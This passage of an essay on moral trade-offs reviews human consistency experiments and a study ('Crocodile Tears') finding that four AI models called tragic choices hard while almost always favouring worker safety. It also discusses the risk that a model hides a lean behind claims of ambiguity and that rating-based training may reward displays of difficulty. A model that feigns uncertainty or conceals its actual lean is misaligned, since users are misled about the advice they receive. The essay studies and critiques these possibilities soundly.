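Each participant answered 21 versions of this question with different numbers, then answered all 21 again after a change in the story. Seventy-one percent chose some compromises in at least one round, killing some civilians to save some of the soldiers.

The researchers wanted to know whether these compromises were consistent or just confused. They used a test from economics called the generalised axiom of revealed preference. It assumes that saving more lives of either kind is better, and looks for sets of choices that no single ranking could explain. Suppose someone makes these two choices:

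| | Situation 1 | Situation 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Soldiers saved per civilian killed | 1.5 | 3.5 |
| What she chooses | Spare no civilians, save 6 million soldiers | Spare 1 million civilians, save 3.5 million soldiers |
| What she could have chosen | Spare 1 million civilians, save 4.5 million soldiers | Spare no civilians, save 7 million soldiers |

In situation 1, she prefers killing a million civilians to save 6 million soldiers over sparing the civilians and saving 4.5 million soldiers. She must therefore also prefer it to sparing the civilians and saving only 3.5 million soldiers. But in situation 2, she spares the civilians and saves 3.5 million soldiers, when killing the civilians would have saved 7 million. She kills civilians when each death saves 1.5 more soldiers, but spares them when each death would save 3.5 more.

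In the basic version of the story, civilians opposed the war and the army had conscripted the soldiers. In that version, 71% of real participants never broke the rule, whereas simulated participants who answered at random typically broke it 61 times in 21 questions. Among those who chose compromises, 59% never broke it. People also changed their answers sensibly when the story changed. Guzmán and colleagues estimated that the average participant gave civilians a weight of 0.61 and soldiers 0.39 in the basic version. The civilians' weight fell to 0.49 if they had supported the war, and rose to 0.80 if the soldiers had volunteered.

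These results count against a theory associated with the psychologist Joshua Greene, in which an emotional alarm forbids harming innocent people and can't be weighed against anything else. Greene answered that his theory allows for compromises. In *Reply to Greene*, Cosmides, Barbato and colleagues (2023) said he had missed their main point, that his theory can't explain compromises that are also consistent.

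The results show that many people can trade one group's lives against another's without contradicting themselves, but this matters less to the dispute about incommensurability than it may seem to. Participants had to answer every question, so they could not say that neither answer was better. Someone who thinks that several weightings are permissible could also pass the test by picking one and keeping to it, as the town could with its school policies. And since both sides of the trade-off consisted of lives, participants had a common unit to count in, which Sartre's student lacked when he had to weigh his mother's need against a war.

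### Letting people put off the choice

If people answer arbitrarily when forced to choose between options they can't rank, letting them decline should make their remaining answers more consistent. *Choice, deferral, and consistency* (Costa-Gomes, Cueva and colleagues, 2022) tested this by having people choose among headphones. The paper retells a story about the economist Thomas Schelling, who went to buy an encyclopedia, found two attractive ones, and left with neither, although he would have bought either if it had been the only one in the shop.

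In two experiments at the University of St Andrews, participants saw 26 selections from a set of five headsets with similar prices but different features. One group had to choose a headset every time, while the other could answer "I'm not choosing now". One in four participants won a headset from a randomly picked selection. Winners who had deferred on that selection then had to choose a headset and lost £1 or 50p. About a third of those who could defer did so at least once.

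The researchers counted how many people in each group made choices that a single ranking could explain:

| | Had to choose | Could defer | Probability of so large a gap by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 55% | 69% | 0.075 |
| Second experiment | 60% | 74% | 0.170 |
| Both together | 57% | 71% | 0.018 |

The difference is statistically significant at the usual 0.05 level only when the two experiments are combined. It also overstates the benefit of deferring, because people who make fewer choices have fewer chances to contradict themselves. Costa-Gomes and colleagues corrected for this by subtracting the share of random choosers who would have passed the same test, which shrank the difference from 14 percentage points to about 4. In a further experiment with lotteries for money, they found no overall difference between the groups.

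The difference was clearest among people who described themselves as indecisive in a questionnaire. Of these, 47% were consistent when they had to choose, compared with 78% when they could defer. For decisive people, the figures were 70% and 72%. This suggests that forcing a choice mostly affects people who find choosing hard, and that a survey with no "I don't know" option may record preferences some respondents don't have.

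Choosing headphones is very different from deciding who gets a liver, and putting off a choice isn't the same as declaring the options incommensurable. People may decline to choose because they are tired, want more information or object to the question. Lichtenstein, Gregory and Irwin (2007), in *What's bad is easy*, point out that someone who finds a question difficult or confusing may welcome help with it, while someone who refuses because the trade-off is taboo may be exercising a right not to answer. An adviser who treats every refusal as a considered judgement will fail the people who wanted help.

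### Four AI models and a factory

In *Crocodile Tears* (*AI and Ethics*, 2026), Hubbard, Kidd and Stupu gave Hanselmann and Tanner's test to four AI models: GPT-4o, DeepSeek V3, Llama 3.2 90b and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They ran each model 15 times in April 2025, starting a new conversation each time, for a total of 60 trials. In each trial, the model answered one taboo, one routine and one tragic scenario, rating the difficulty of each decision and marking its choice on a sliding scale between the two options.

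In one of the tragic scenarios, the model had the role of chief executive of a company whose Chinese factory is dangerous and polluting. The company can afford to improve workplace safety (option 1) or protect the environment (option 2), but not both. In the other tragic scenario, option 1 was flood protection and option 2 was job training.

| Trade-off | Average difficulty | Option 1 | Midpoint | Option 2 |
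|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taboo | 2.30 | 60 trials (100%) | 0 | 0 |
| Routine | 4.93 | 26 (43.33%) | 31 (51.67%) | 3 (5%) |
| Tragic | 4.69 | 52 (86.67%) | 6 (10%) | 2 (3.33%) |

The models rated tragic and routine trade-offs about equally hard, and taboo ones much easier. But they chose the midpoint in more than half of the routine trade-offs, and nearly always chose option 1 in the tragic ones. Hubbard and colleagues conclude that the models sounded torn while following a fixed order of values that put immediate human safety first. The researchers say this would be a sign of duplicity in a person.

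Kidd makes the charge more sharply in *Trusting AI with Ethical Questions?* (Edmond & Lily Safra Center for Ethics, 2026), where he compares the models to a politician who pretends to agonise and then does the predictable thing. The Ash Center, a research centre at Harvard, announced the paper by describing "sweeping, decisive choices" made despite stated uncertainty. The journal version's abstract is more cautious, describing the gap between difficulty and decisiveness only as "potentially undermining trustworthiness".

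### Agreement is not certainty

A speaker can keep giving the same answer without being sure of it, so consistency alone doesn't support the charge of duplicity. Suppose an adviser thinks there is a 55% chance that safety at work is the better investment and a 45% chance that the environment is. If she is asked 60 times and always recommends the likelier option, she will say "safety" every time, and each time she can truthfully add that she finds the decision very hard.

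The sliding scale gives a better idea of how firmly the models chose. On the scale that Hanselmann and Tanner used, 1 means clearly in favour of option 1, 4 is the midpoint and 7 means clearly in favour of option 2. The models averaged 1.48 for taboo trade-offs and 2.65 for tragic ones, so they favoured option 1 less firmly when both values were sacred. Their average difficulty rating for tragic trade-offs was 4.69 out of 7, only a little above the midpoint. Finding a choice fairly hard is consistent with leaning towards one option.

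Hubbard and colleagues compare the models with people, who they say choose more or less at random in tragic and routine trade-offs. Hanselmann and Tanner's averages only partly support this. In their second experiment, students' answers to the two tragic scenarios averaged 3.96 and 3.93, almost at the midpoint. But in the first experiment, students choosing between safety at work and saving jobs averaged 2.79, close to the models' 2.65. In the routine scenario, students leaned to one side in both experiments.

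The students' answers could average out at the midpoint even if nobody chose at random, because half may have firmly favoured safety and the other half the environment. To find out whether people are as stable as the models, researchers would have to ask the same person the same question 15 times, with no memory of her earlier answers. The 60 model trials are closer to answers from 4 respondents than from 60. Four coin tosses all match one time in eight, and models that learned from much of the same text are more likely than that to agree.

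The order of the options may also partly explain which one was favoured. Worker safety and flood protection were always option 1, and Hubbard and colleagues do not report reversing the order. Hanselmann and Tanner varied the order in their second experiment. In the routine trade-offs, where no sacred value favoured either side, the models chose option 1 in 26 trials and option 2 in 3. Reversing the options would show whether they preferred what the first job offered or whichever option came first.

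The models' difficulty ratings for the routine trade-offs seem oddly high. In Hanselmann and Tanner's second experiment, people rated these trade-offs at 3.77, well below the tragic ones, while the models rated them at 4.93. Claude 3.7 Sonnet rated the routine choice at least as hard as the tragic one in 14 of its 15 trials. One possible explanation is that the scenario didn't specify the applicant's savings and tastes, which affect which of the two jobs is better. A model that chose the midpoint may have been responding sensibly to this missing information.

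With only two tragic scenarios, one about factory safety and one about floods, it is also hard to tell a general rule about human safety from a judgement about these cases. The results describe models from the spring of 2025, which Kidd himself calls "now outdated", and may not hold for their successors.

According to the online essay *How LLMs Reason About Morality (Not Like You)*, Chiu and colleagues wrote 150 dilemmas to test how well models reason within a given ethical tradition, such as utilitarianism or Kant's ethics. A model could do well on this test without being able to recommend what to do when the traditions conflict. Researchers could use the same dilemmas to study how models handle such conflicts by asking a model for a verdict under each tradition, then checking whether its overall recommendation mentions the conflict.

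Some of the criticism in *Crocodile Tears* still holds. Four models from four companies leaned the same way, and a user who asked any of them would not have learned that a reasonable person could lean the other way unless the model said so. If one consultant favours safety over the environment, others may balance her out, but a model gives the same advice to everybody who asks. In the Ash Center's *Q & A*, Hubbard complains that models present such values as if they were neutral. That complaint applies whether or not the models were certain, and they could address it by stating how much weight they give each value.

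### What developers ask of their models

Developers publish documents on how their models should handle moral disagreement. In its Model Spec, OpenAI asks its models to give the relevant context on moral questions and to present several viewpoints where reasonable people disagree. It makes an exception for violations of basic human rights, which the models should plainly call wrong.

In the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026, Anthropic asks Claude to treat moral questions with calibrated uncertainty and, by default, not to volunteer opinions on divisive issues such as abortion. If a user asks directly, Claude may decline to share its view while acknowledging that it has one. Anthropic also discourages deliberately vague answers, which it distinguishes from openly declining to answer.

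Both documents focus more on public controversies than on people who have a decision to make. If a model stays out of the abortion debate, citizens argue it among themselves, as they would have anyway. But a village president who has to spend her budget by the end of the month needs help deciding how to spend it.

The provision about acknowledging a view is also useful here. A model can honestly withhold its recommendation by saying "I lean one way, but I'd rather not influence you." If it leans one way but says only that the question is ambiguous, the user may conclude that it has no leaning.

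### Whether a model should withhold its recommendation

Hubbard and colleagues suggest that models should explain their reasoning and the weights they give to different values. They also suggest, as a simple fix, that models should point out the moral ambiguity and give no recommendation. These suggestions are hard to combine. A model can list the values at stake without recommending anything, but if it also gives their weights, the user can usually work out the recommendation.

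The simple fix would encourage people to notice that they face a moral choice and to make it themselves. It would also keep a few companies from steering millions of decisions. That danger is real. In *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment* (2023), Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl showed people advice from ChatGPT for or against sacrificing one person to save five. People's judgements shifted towards the advice they had read, even when they knew it came from a chatbot. Yet about 80% said they would have reached the same judgement without the advice.

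People also seem to like such advice. Hubbard and colleagues cite a finding that Americans rated GPT-4o's ethical advice as slightly more trustworthy and thoughtful than that of *The Ethicist*, a *New York Times* column. If people react to a model as Tetlock's participants reacted to Robert, they may trust it more when it presents a decision as difficult, whatever it recommends. Companies that train models on users' ratings could then unintentionally reward this display of difficulty, though none of these experiments tested that.

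But a model can only withhold advice on tragic trade-offs if it can recognise them, and Wang doubts that current systems can identify incommensurable options. The difficulty ratings in *Crocodile Tears* would be a poor guide to which trade-offs are tragic. If developers had told each model to give no recommendation when its difficulty rating was above 5, GPT-4o would usually have behaved as intended, since it averaged 5.37 for tragic trade-offs and 4.88 for routine ones. Claude averaged 4.60 for tragic trade-offs and 5.61 for routine ones, so it would usually have advised the chief executive about the factory and refused to help someone choose between two jobs.

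A standard disclaimer that a choice is ambiguous can also be false. The case of the weapon borrowed from a dangerous friend has a clear answer, even though honesty and safety conflict and both may count as sacred. A disclaimer added to a model's answers whenever two sacred values were involved would mislead the borrower more than a slight, openly stated lean.

Withholding a recommendation has drawbacks even when the options really are incommensurable. The village president still has to decide, and a model that lists the considerations on each side influences her through their order and how vividly it describes the floods. If she doesn't notice this emphasis, it is harder for her to discount than an open recommendation.

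In the factory case, a model could avoid most of these problems with an answer such as this:

> I lean towards making the factory safer, because your workers are in danger now. I'm giving immediate danger more weight than slower harm, and a reasonable board could do the opposite. If the waste is reaching anyone's drinking water, I'd change my answer. Whichever you choose, the people you don't help will have a fair complaint, so I'd tell them when you expect to get to them.

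The answer includes both losses, and the chief executive can see which judgement the recommendation depends on. But it still favours one option, so it might influence her as much as an unqualified verdict would. Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl compared advice for one side with advice for the other, so their experiment doesn't show whether admitting doubt weakens the advice's influence.

Researchers could test how stating a lean affects people by giving them the same dilemma with one of three replies: a flat recommendation, a recommendation that shows the weight given to each consideration, or a list of considerations with no recommendation. Half of each group would get a version that favoured the opposite option or, for the list, put that option first. If people who saw the weights followed the advice less blindly and could explain why someone else might reject it, that would support stating a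 lean openly. If they followed it as readily as others followed the flat recommendation, Hubbard and colleagues would have a better case for withholding it. The lists would need the same scrutiny, because their order might also steer people.
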